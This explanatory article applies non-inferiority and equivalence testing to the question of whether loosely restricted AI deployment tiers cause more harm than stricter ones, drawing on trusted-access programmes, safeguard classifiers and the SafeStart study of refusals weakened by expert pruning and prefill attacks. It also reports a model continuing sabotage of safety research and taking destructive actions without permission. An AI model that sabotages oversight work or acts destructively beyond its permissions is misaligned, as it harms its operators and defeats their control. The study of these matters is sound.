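# Testing whether a less restricted AI deployment causes no more harm than a stricter one

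## What is being compared when two AI deployments differ in their restrictions?

Companies that build large AI models limit what those models will do for the public. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write malicious software, or the company may send a question about a dangerous virus to a weaker model. These limits also hinder legitimate work, because a security engineer testing an employer's network sends much the same requests as a criminal trying to break into it. During 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI responded by offering the same or nearly the same model at several levels of restriction. They opened the loosest levels only to customers they had checked.

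People who defend a less restricted AI deployment often argue that it causes no more harm than a stricter one. This is a claim about how often certain events happen, and statisticians have methods for testing such claims. They developed these methods largely for medical trials, where researchers may want to show that a more convenient drug works about as well as the standard one. To apply these methods to AI, researchers must first define the two deployments. The *strict configuration* has more restrictions on what the AI will do than the *light configuration*.

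### What restrictions consist of

Some restrictions are trained into the model itself. Developers use refusal training to make a model decline certain requests, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. To undo this training, a developer has to retrain the model or replace it.

Classifiers are separate from the main model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Anthropic's description of them as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during an interaction and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results and was released with its Claude Fable 5 model, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. A second language model then checks any suspicious traffic, and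 the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a less capable model answers instead (a *fallback*), and the app tells the user. Programmers who use Fable 5 through the company's programming interface get a refusal with a reason by default, and have to turn on fallback themselves. The same configuration can therefore give one user a weaker answer and another user no answer.

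Other restrictions limit who can use an AI and what actions it can take. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a government photo ID from individual applicants. A company that wants to run offensive security tests must attest to background checks, outbound network controls and devices that it manages itself. When the AI works as an agent, running commands and using tools on its own, developers can also limit what it can access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an "auto-review" mode that evaluates an agent's riskier actions before they run and can block them. Monitoring works more slowly. For example, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many separate requests.

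### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as two configurations of the same model weights. Anyone could use Fable. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for this group.

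The fallback greatly affects what a user can do. In one test in the system card, models had to turn known crashes in a version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests. Fable's behaviour over a day's traffic is therefore a mixture of two models' behaviour, while a Mythos user whose cyber safeguards are off gets the stronger model for cyber work too.

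Restrictions can also vary by subject, so the two names do not mark the ends of a single scale. At launch Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cyber ones in place. A biologist in that programme would have fewer safeguards than the public on biology and chemistry requests and the same safeguards on cyber requests.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents one model under two names, one open to everybody and the other to organisations that apply. The cyber programme now has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access (up to 75 users by default) and Specialized Access (up to 25).

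### OpenAI's access levels

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels into which OpenAI divided GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The first is the default model with standard safeguards. The second is the same model under Trusted Access for Cyber, where verified defenders get fewer refusals. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is the most permissive and is meant for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. Trusted Access for Cyber is an example of *trusted access*, a programme that gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions.

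OpenAI published sample answers that show how the levels differ. One request was for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, with documentation. At the default level, either a filter flagged the chat or the model declined to write the exploit and offered defensive material, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. Under Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against. A follow-up request was to try the exploit on a live target. The Trusted Access version declined and offered to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and verified it on a local test service.

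In August OpenAI expanded a successor programme called Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders general-purpose models, among them the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red gave them models that OpenAI had trained specially for security work. The company then measured how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

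| Arrangement | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For the hardest requests, removing the outer filters barely changed the completion rate, because the underlying model still refused. Retraining the model changed the rate a great deal. On ordinary defensive work, however, OpenAI says the filters did block legitimate users. Completion rates also don't measure harm, since a model that completes 95% of the hardest requests for honest researchers may do no damage.

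### A restriction level is a bundle

GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from the default GPT-5.5 in more than its willingness to answer. OpenAI describes it as "primarily trained to be more permissive", so its weights are different. Its users are different too, since OpenAI first offered it to defenders of critical infrastructure. It also comes with stronger identity checks, closer monitoring for misuse and an agreed scope of use.

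Some of these changes should increase harm and others should reduce it. If GPT-5.5-Cyber turned out to have a low harm rate, the permissive training might be harmless, or the vetting might have kept out everyone who would have abused it. Which explanation is right matters if someone proposes changing only one part of the bundle. For example, evidence that the light configuration is safe among vetted defenders is only weak evidence that it would be safe if OpenAI opened it to the public.

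A bundle can also change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 came out in June, returned from a suspension in July with a stricter cyber classifier, and got a looser biology filter in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August change cut biology blocks by about 85%. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but OpenAI's table of access levels shows that at the end of November Blue left standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who compare "Blue" with "standard" therefore have to specify which model they mean and in which weeks.

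An account also doesn't always belong to one configuration. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, an approved user turns Daybreak on with a switch that is off by default and applies request by request, so the same person can use both the strict and the light configuration on the same day.

### Counting harm

A *harmful event* is one occurrence that meets a written definition of harm, counted once per stated unit, such as a session or an account. The written definition matters because the same text can be harmful or not depending on who asked for it. For example, if the definition is "the AI helps someone attack a system without its owner's permission" and a user asks GPT-5.5-Cyber to try an exploit on a live target, the answer is a harmful event when the user is a thief and ordinary work when the user owns the target.

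*Exposure* is the amount of use in which events could have occurred, for example the number of sessions. The *harm rate* is the first divided by the second:

harm rate = harmful events ÷ exposure

Analysts usually give the rate of harmful events for a convenient number of sessions, such as 10,000. Twenty harmful events in 10,000 sessions and forty in 20,000 are the same rate.

The result of a comparison can reverse depending on whether harm is counted per account, per session or per message. Suppose 1,000 accounts use each configuration for a month. People who meet fewer refusals tend to keep going, so suppose also that the less restricted group opens twice as many sessions and sends four times as many messages.

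| Unit of counting | Strict: harmful / total | Light: harmful / total | Strict, per 10,000 | Light, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 40 / 100,000 | 120 / 400,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Session | 20 / 10,000 | 40 / 20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Account | 10 / 1,000 | 16 / 1,000 | 100 | 160 |

In the same month of data, the light configuration looks safer than the stricter one per message, equal per session, and 60% worse per account. It has three times as many harmful messages, but its per-message rate is lower because it has more than three times as many harmless ones. The number of accounts is harder to inflate in this way, at least when the two groups are fixed in advance, but the per-account rate counts an account with one harmful session the same as an account with fifty.

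Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns (steps of the agent's work). The flag rate is therefore 99% per episode but under 4% per turn, counting turns up to the flag. These figures measure flags rather than harms, but a harm rate would depend on the choice of unit in the same way.

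### Confidence intervals, p-values and power

Any observed harm rate is partly luck. If the same people used the same system for another month, the count would come out a little different. Three standard ideas deal with this, and one small example covers them. Suppose that analysts observe 10,000 sessions under each configuration and find 20 harmful ones under the strict configuration and 26 under the light one. The difference is 6 per 10,000 sessions. (The figures below treat sessions as independent and use the usual normal approximation.)

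A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. Here the 95% interval runs from about 7 fewer harmful sessions per 10,000 under the light configuration to about 19 more. The "95%" means that if analysts repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference.

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one under some assumption, usually that the two true rates are equal. In the example it is about 0.38. Researchers by convention call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two rates are equal.

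*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will reach statistical significance when a real difference of a given size exists. Suppose the true rates are 30 harmful sessions per 10,000 under the light configuration and 20 per 10,000 under the strict one. A study with 10,000 sessions on each side would detect this 50% increase only about 29% of the time. Power grows with the amount of data and the size of the difference.

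### The claim, and who acts on it

The claim under study is that loosening a given set of restrictions does not raise harm by more than an acceptable amount. With a *margin* for the largest increase in harm rate that is acceptable, fixed before anyone sees the data, it reads:

light harm rate − strict harm rate < margin

Developers already come close to claiming that a less restricted deployment causes no more harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and called the safeguards just as robust. If both statements are right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. But robustness is a property of the filter, so the rate of harm to people and systems could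 still change, particularly because the underlying model also changed between the two versions.

The people who act on such claims make different comparisons. Developers set the levels and choose who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the security industry. For developers, the comparison covers everyone who might use a level.

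Governments can overrule developers' decisions about restrictions. Days after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and the US government barred foreign users from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it took both models offline. It argued that most of its other models could find the same flaw, and so in effect that Fable 5 added little extra harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that around 100 security researchers signed an open letter against the restriction. Fable 5 returned about three weeks later with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic accepted that it would also flag more harmless requests. The government has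 since taken an ongoing role in some decisions, and it works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access.

Customers make the narrowest decision. On most of Anthropic's business products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the access to particular roles or workspaces, and OpenAI leaves a similar choice to its customers' administrators. The administrator compares the firm's own staff with the looser setting to the same staff without it. Deliberate misuse may be a smaller worry there than misalignment. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from both, and an agent that oversteps its instructions may cause damage on the customer's own network.

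## Why is "no significant difference" not evidence of equal safety, and which test is?

Suppose a developer monitors 200,000 sessions under each configuration. It finds 40 harmful sessions under the strict configuration and 46 under the light one, or 2.0 and 2.3 per 10,000. The difference is 0.3 per 10,000, and comparing the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.52, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The developer can truthfully report "no significant difference in harm".

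A customer or regulator should conclude almost nothing from a report of "no significant difference." An ordinary significance test assumes that the two rates are equal, and analysts reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. This is cautious when a drug company wants to show that its drug works, because the company has to produce evidence against the assumption. But when a developer wants to show that a looser deployment does no more harm, the test assumes the conclusion the developer wants, and a weak study will usually fail to reject it.

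A study can easily miss a real increase in harm. Suppose loosening the restrictions raises the rate from 2 to 3 harmful sessions per 10,000. A study with 200,000 sessions per configuration would still find "no significant difference" about 48% of the time, and a study with 20,000 would do so about 90% of the time, so a developer with less data is more likely to get this result. Random mistakes in labeling which sessions were harmful also tend to make a real difference harder to detect.

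### Absence of evidence

Statisticians have warned about this mistake for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. A test at the usual cut-off has the same 5% chance when there is no difference, so the significance test could hardly distinguish the two cases. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

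The same mistake can also hide a benefit. Altman and Bland mention 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant effect on deaths. The combined data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Doctors had been slow to recognise this because most of the individual trials looked negative. Altman and Bland also warn, "Where risks are small P values may well mislead", which applies directly to harmful AI sessions.

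AI evaluations often have very small samples. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none of 10 disk problems with the smallest flaws and 5 of 8 with larger ones. After correction for the number of tests in the study, the p-value for the trend was 0.084. Treating "not significant" as "no difference" here would mean ignoring a gap between 0% and 63%.

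### The non-inferiority test

Analysts can fix the problem by starting from the opposite assumption, that the light configuration is unacceptably worse. The study then has to produce evidence against that. No study can confirm that two rates are exactly equal, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, unless it covers the entire population. But a study can show that any increase is smaller than the margin, which in this example is 1 harmful session per 10,000. (How to choose it is a separate question about how much extra harm is tolerable.)

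Write Δ for the true increase in the harm rate, light minus strict, and m for the margin. The two hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: Δ ≥ m (the light configuration is worse by the margin or more)

alternative hypothesis: Δ < m (any increase is smaller than the margin)

Now write d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in d. For rare events, the variance of a count is about as large as the count itself. With n sessions under each configuration, this gives:

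SE = √(strict events + light events) ÷ n

In the example this is √86 ÷ 200,000, or 0.464 per 10,000. The test statistic is the distance from the margin to the observed difference, counted in standard errors:

z = (d − m) ÷ SE

Analysts reject the null hypothesis if z is below −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 5% of the time. They measure from m because it is the smallest unacceptable increase, so data that are hard to reconcile with an increase of m are even harder to reconcile with a larger one. Here z is (0.3 − 1) ÷ 0.464, or −1.51, which gives a p-value of about 0.066, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority.

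The condition z < −1.645 can also take a form that is easier to read off a chart:

d + 1.645 × SE < m

The left side is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for the increase. In the example it is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.464, or about 1.06, just above the margin. This bound is also the upper end of the two-sided 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. Anyone with a published 90% interval can therefore do the test by checking whether its upper end is below the margin.

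Medical researchers use this rule. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an AI paper that borrows the method, gives the example of CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial's researchers had decided to accept the reduced treatment if the upper limit of the 90% interval was below 8 percentage points. They found a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the reduced treatment passed. Some trials use a stricter 95% interval, with which the upper limit in the harmful-session example would be 1.21.

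The non-inferiority test gives developers a reason to collect more data. Suppose a small study finds 4 harmful sessions in 20,000 under each configuration, a rate of 2 per 10,000. The observed rates are identical, so the ordinary test gives a p-value of 1, which looks like perfect equality. But the upper bound on the increase is about 2.3 per 10,000, so the study has too little data to rule out a doubling of the harm rate, and it fails the non-inferiority test by a wide margin.

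The 40-versus-46 study fails much more narrowly. With 44 harmful sessions under the light configuration instead of 46, the bound would have been about 0.95 and the study would have passed. A difference of two sessions is well within chance variation, so readers should not rely much on either verdict without the interval.

A non-inferiority test also assumes that there is some reason to accept a small loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the typical case as a new model with practical advantages, such as lower cost or simpler implementation, that its performance score doesn't capture. For a light configuration, the advantage that could justify a small increase in harm is usually fewer refusals for legitimate users.

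### The same rates with more data

Now suppose that the developer keeps observing and the two rates stay exactly where they were. Only the number of sessions changes:

| Sessions per configuration | Harmful: strict / light | p-value for equal rates | 90% interval for the increase, per 10,000 | Increase shown to be under 1 per 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40 / 46 | 0.52 | −0.46 to 1.06 | No |
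| 1,000,000 | 200 / 230 | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.64 | Yes |
| 2,000,000 | 400 / 460 | 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.54 | Yes |

With 1,000,000 sessions per configuration, the upper bound falls to about 0.64 and the light configuration passes. With 2,000,000, it passes by a wider margin, but it is now also significantly worse than the strict configuration.

These verdicts are consistent because "non-inferior" means "not worse by the margin or more", not simply "not worse". The p-value of 0.04 is evidence that the true increase is above 0, and the non-inferiority result is evidence that it is below the margin of 1. An increase of 0.3 satisfies both. In the first row, by contrast, the data are compatible both with no increase and with one slightly larger than the margin.

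For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, had set 10 percentage points as the largest gap between a model's scores in the two languages that would count as equivalent. On the subset of tasks with matched puzzles, four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but the gap was at most 4.8 points. The paper called the two sets of scores "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

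A developer whose data match the third row should report both results. The light configuration produced 60 more harmful sessions in 2,000,000, and the difference was probably not due to chance. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the margin and on what a harmful session involves, and more data will not settle the question.

A study can also show that a looser deployment is too harmful. If the light configuration had produced 90 harmful sessions in the first 200,000, the 90% interval would run from about 1.6 to 3.4 per 10,000. The whole interval would be above the margin, so the developer would have good evidence of an unacceptable increase. When the interval includes the margin, the study is inconclusive.

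### When both directions matter

An equivalence test adds a second one-sided test in the opposite direction. The second null hypothesis is that Δ ≤ −m, meaning the light configuration is *better* by at least the margin. Analysts reject it if (d + m) ÷ SE is above 1.645. They conclude that the configurations are equivalent only if they reject both null hypotheses, which happens exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −m and m. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the two tests and the interval rule as "a single decision expressed two ways".

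Running two tests at 5% each gives at most a 5% chance of a false claim of equivalence, not 10%. The true difference can't be above m and below −m at the same time, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. Analysts would make a false claim only by mistakenly rejecting that one, and its test limits the chance of this to 5%.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, applied the method to drug formulations, where researchers needed to show that two versions of a drug deliver about the same amount of it to the body. They commonly used what Schuirmann called the power approach. They ran an ordinary test for a difference at the 0.05 level and treated a non-significant result as good evidence of equivalence if the study's estimated power was at least 80%.

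The power requirement stops researchers from drawing conclusions from tiny studies, but the approach can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a study has 400,000 sessions per configuration, which gives it about 81% power to detect an increase from 2 to 3 per 10,000. It finds 80 harmful sessions under the strict configuration and 105 under the light one. The p-value is 0.066, so the developer could claim equivalence under the power approach, even though the upper bound on the increase is 1.18 per 10,000. The study with 2,000,000 sessions has an upper bound of only 0.54 per 10,000, but it fails the power approach because its p-value is 0.04. The power approach therefore rejects the light configuration in the study with the smaller increase and more data.

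For a loosened AI deployment, the one-sided test, non-inferiority, is usually the right one. Suppose the light configuration produced 10 harmful sessions in 200,000 and the strict one produced 40 in the same number. The 90% interval for the difference in harm rates, light minus strict, would run from about −2.1 to −0.9 per 10,000 sessions. The light configuration would easily pass the non-inferiority test but fail the equivalence test, because its harm rate is too far below the strict one's. Almost nobody would want to block it for that reason, although such a surprising drop might justify checking the monitoring.

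A two-sided test is needed when one set of data has to substitute for another. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes this test for checking whether a language model's answers can replace those of human subjects, since an estimate that is too low is as misleading as one that is too high. A developer needs the same test to reuse one configuration's results for another, or to pool harm data from both. Refusal rates can also call for a two-sided test, because a rise blocks more legitimate users and a fall may let more attackers through.

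### Differences and ratios

The margin so far has been a difference of 1 extra harmful session per 10,000. A developer could also set it as a ratio, such as requiring the light harm rate to be less than 1.5 times the strict one. When the strict rate is 2 per 10,000, the two margins allow the same increase, from 2 to 3. At other rates, they allow different increases. If the strict rate is 0.2 per 10,000, the difference margin allows a sixfold increase to 1.2, while the ratio margin allows an increase to 0.3. If the strict rate is 20, the ratio margin allows 10 extra harmful sessions per 10,000.

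Analysts usually test a ratio on the logarithmic scale, where its chance error is closer to normally distributed. When both configurations have the same exposure, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1 ÷ strict events + 1 ÷ light events). For 40 and 46 events, the ratio is 1.15 and its upper bound is 1.64. The bound falls to 1.35 with 1,000,000 sessions per configuration and to 1.29 with 2,000,000. With a ratio margin of 1.5, the verdicts are the same as before.

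The results change with a tighter ratio. *Equivalence Tests*, part of the documentation for the marginaleffects statistics package, includes an example with a limit of 1.25, a familiar figure from drug testing. The light configuration would fail against that limit even with 2,000,000 sessions, although it passes easily with a difference margin of 1 per 10,000. Developers have to fix both the scale (ratio or difference) and the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose whichever scale gives a pass.

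A difference in harm rates is usually more useful for estimating total harm, because multiplying it by the number of sessions gives the expected number of extra events. A ratio is more useful for applying a result to a group with a different baseline rate, but only if loosening the restrictions multiplies harm by a similar factor in both groups. A ratio also can't be calculated when the strict configuration has no harmful events, because that would mean dividing by zero.

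### Paired tests on the same prompts

Before release, developers often send the same prompts to both configurations. The results then come in pairs, and analysts can use much smaller samples. Suppose that 1,000 prompts give these results:

| | Strict answer harmful | Strict answer harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Light answer harmful** | 42 | 18 |
| **Light answer harmless** | 8 | 932 |

The light configuration gives 60 harmful answers and the strict one gives 50, a difference of 1 percentage point. The configurations agree on 974 prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the 18 prompts where only the light answer is harmful and the 8 where only the strict answer is.

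McNemar's test uses only these 26 disagreements. If neither configuration were more harmful, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is twice the probability of getting 8 or fewer heads in 26 tosses, which is about 0.076. But this is also a test for a difference, so a large p-value would not show that the configurations are equally safe.

To test for non-inferiority, analysts need a confidence interval for the paired difference. A common choice is the interval Toshiro Tango published in 1998. For each possible value of the true difference, the analyst works out how much chance variation to expect if that value were correct, and keeps the values that fit the data. The method works well even when there are few disagreements. In this example, the upper end of the 90% Tango interval is about 1.9 percentage points, so the test passes with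 a margin of 2 points. If the analyst treated the paired answers as independent samples, the upper end would be about 2.7 and the test would fail.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much pairing helps in practice. Compression makes models cheaper to run, and developers often describe it as nearly harmless to accuracy. To show that a compressed model's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, is within 2 points of the original's, a developer would typically need 2,164 questions with pairing and 7,727 without it.

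Singh also found that a model can change a lot while its average accuracy stays the same. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had the same accuracy as its baseline, but in 128 of them it got different questions right. Similarly, two AI configurations could give the same number of harmful answers, one to requests about fraud and the other to requests about explosives. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compressed models were equivalent to their originals, and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

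*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that researchers who claim two measurement conditions agree need an equivalence test with a margin set in advance, and that "we observed no effect" is not a valid procedure. Its main example is a limit on how many of a model's word probabilities a programming interface returns. The limit changed the measured gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy by at most 0.00006, well inside the margin of 0.02, so the audit found equivalence.

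The audit then compared three other pairs of settings on 198 difficult science questions, and all three results were inconclusive. In one, the interval excluded zero, which was evidence of a difference, but the audit couldn't tell whether that difference was larger than the margin. An ordinary significance test would have produced one "significant" result and two that readers might well have taken for agreement.

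Live traffic rarely comes in pairs, because each user talks to one configuration and adapts to its answers. The paired method is therefore mostly for testing before release, and it measures how models respond to chosen prompts rather than what users do with the answers.

### SafeStart

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, November 2026) used a paired non-inferiority test on harmful answers. It studied mixture-of-experts models, which process each word or word fragment with a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. Operators can make such a model faster by using fewer experts. The study found that on some models this also weakens refusals while barely changing scores on ordinary accuracy tests, so an operator can loosen a deployment by accident.

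With SafeStart, their proposed fix, the model uses its normal number of experts while it reads the prompt and writes the first eight fragments of its answer, and fewer after that. The researchers tested it on 889 harmful requests that they had not used to design the method, with an added instruction not to refuse. Each model answered the requests with its normal number of experts, with fewer experts throughout, and with SafeStart. Another AI model, Llama Guard 3, judged which answers were harmful.

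On 28 October, before generating any of these answers, the researchers fixed the rule for non-inferiority. The upper end of the 90% Tango interval for the paired change had to be below 3 percentage points. The table gives the change in the share of harmful answers, compared with the original model:

| Model | Fewer experts throughout | SafeStart | SafeStart non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points | Yes |
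| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points | No |

On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the observed increase of 2.6 is below the margin of 3, but its upper bound is not. A developer who ignored the uncertainty would have declared a pass. The researchers correctly reported a failure under their own rule.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they set the margin after running the first two models in the wider study, so they had seen some results when they chose it. The margin is also close to the size of the measurement noise. When they reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 percentage points, because the hardware doesn't reproduce its calculations exactly. They could hardly have used a much tighter margin without running the models several times.

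Non-inferiority to the original Qwen1.5-MoE means that SafeStart adds little harm to a model that is already easy to misuse. On an earlier set of 472 requests with the same instruction, the original model gave harmful answers 46.6% of the time. The non-inferiority result is also specific to this kind of attack. When a different attack dictated the opening words of the answer, the rate of harmful answers from another model, Ling-lite, was 12.5 percentage points higher with SafeStart than in its original form.

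### The Bayesian alternative

The tests so far limit how often analysts would reach a wrong conclusion over many studies. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that this particular light configuration is acceptable, which is what most decision-makers want to know. Analysts start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believed before the study, and use the data to update it to a *posterior*.

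Suppose the strict configuration produces 40 harmful sessions in 200,000 and the light one produces 46 in 200,000. Under a prior that treats all differences as equally likely, there is a 93% probability that the light configuration adds fewer than 1 harmful session per 10,000, and a 74% probability that it is more harmful than the strict one. These probabilities summarize the data better than "no significant difference" does. With 1,000,000 sessions per configuration and the same harm rates, the probability that the increase is below 1 per 10,000 rises above 99.9%.

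The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior, especially when harmful events are rare. Suppose the developer was 95% sure before the study that loosening would change the rate by less than about 1 per 10,000 in either direction. The same 86 harmful sessions would then give a 99.3% probability that the increase is acceptable. A confident developer needs less evidence, but a regulator may not share that confidence. The prior therefore has to be public and fixed in advance, like the margin, and analysts should also report the result under a more pessimistic one.

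Bayesian analysts use margins too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on shortening AI evaluations, uses a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter. Analysts accept equivalence if the most credible values of the difference all lie inside this region and reject it if they all lie outside. Otherwise, the result is undecided. In two cases, scoring each answer only as right or wrong left too much uncertainty to decide. The paper attributes these results to a lack of evidence rather than a detected difference, and both cases passed with a wider region.

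Another Bayesian method, the Bayes factor, measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied it to 43 results reported as showing no effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. The evidence for "no effect" was strong on average but varied greatly, which the p-values alone would not have revealed. Larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. A standard Bayes factor has a drawback for safety decisions, because it usually compares an effect of exactly zero with a range of other effects, whereas the decision depends on whether the increase in harm is below the margin.

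### "Similar to that of Opus 4.8"

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". Anthropic uses "misaligned behaviour" to cover both harmful actions the model takes on its own, such as deception, and cooperation with a user's misuse. The claim compares two models rather than two sets of restrictions, but the logic is the same.

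The evidence comes from an automated audit in which Anthropic had AI investigators probe each model in about 2,900 sessions, based on about 1,450 scenarios. Another model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures. The system card shows average scores with 95% confidence intervals, which is better than only claiming "no difference". But Anthropic's account of the audit includes no margin for what counts as similar and no equivalence test. For actions that the models took on their own initiative, Anthropic reports very low scores with mostly overlapping intervals.

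Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of similarity. In the example with 2,000,000 sessions per configuration, the 95% interval for the harm rate is 1.80 to 2.20 per 10,000 under the strict configuration and 2.09 to 2.51 under the light one. The intervals overlap, but the difference is statistically significant. An interval for the difference itself would be more useful, and Anthropic could probably make it narrower by pairing sessions that started from the same scenario. With so many sessions, the models might well pass an equivalence test at a reasonable margin, but Anthropic hasn't shown that they do.

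The overall score also doesn't show that some behavior got worse. In a separate test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which earlier Claude models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that point and let the newer models continue. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to have a wider impact. Anthropic reports that these differences were statistically significant, although it flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the models sessions in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8.

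So "similar" fairly describes the audit's average scores, but it doesn't apply to every kind of harm, and Anthropic has not demonstrated equivalence. The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour in the automated audit. Without a margin, readers can't tell how large a change must be to count as a "slight regression" rather than "similar", or how large a regression would be unacceptable.

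## Which harms are counted when each configuration can cause harms the other cannot?

The running example compared 40 harmful sessions under the strict configuration with 46 under the light one, in 200,000 sessions each, without specifying the kinds of harm. Suppose both configurations can produce all of those kinds, such as help with fraud, and a wider review finds 55 more harmful sessions. In 30 of them, the light configuration gave a user cyberattack help that the strict one would have blocked. In the other 25, the strict configuration refused legitimate defensive work, and an organisation suffered damage as a result. These 55 sessions involve *tier-specific harms*, kinds of harm that only one of the two configurations can produce.

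The light configuration's total is 15%, 90% or 17% higher than the strict one's, depending on which of these sessions the analysts include. More data would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one to use.

### What an estimand specifies

A study's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for regulators and drug companies, describes an estimand in drug trials as a summary of what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each treatment. The equivalent for AI is what would happen if the same users, with the same aims, had the strict configuration or the light one.

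*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, lists five parts of an estimand. Four of them are fairly easy to carry over to AI:

- The treatments might be GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards and the same model under Daybreak Blue, in stated weeks.
- The population might be all approved defenders.
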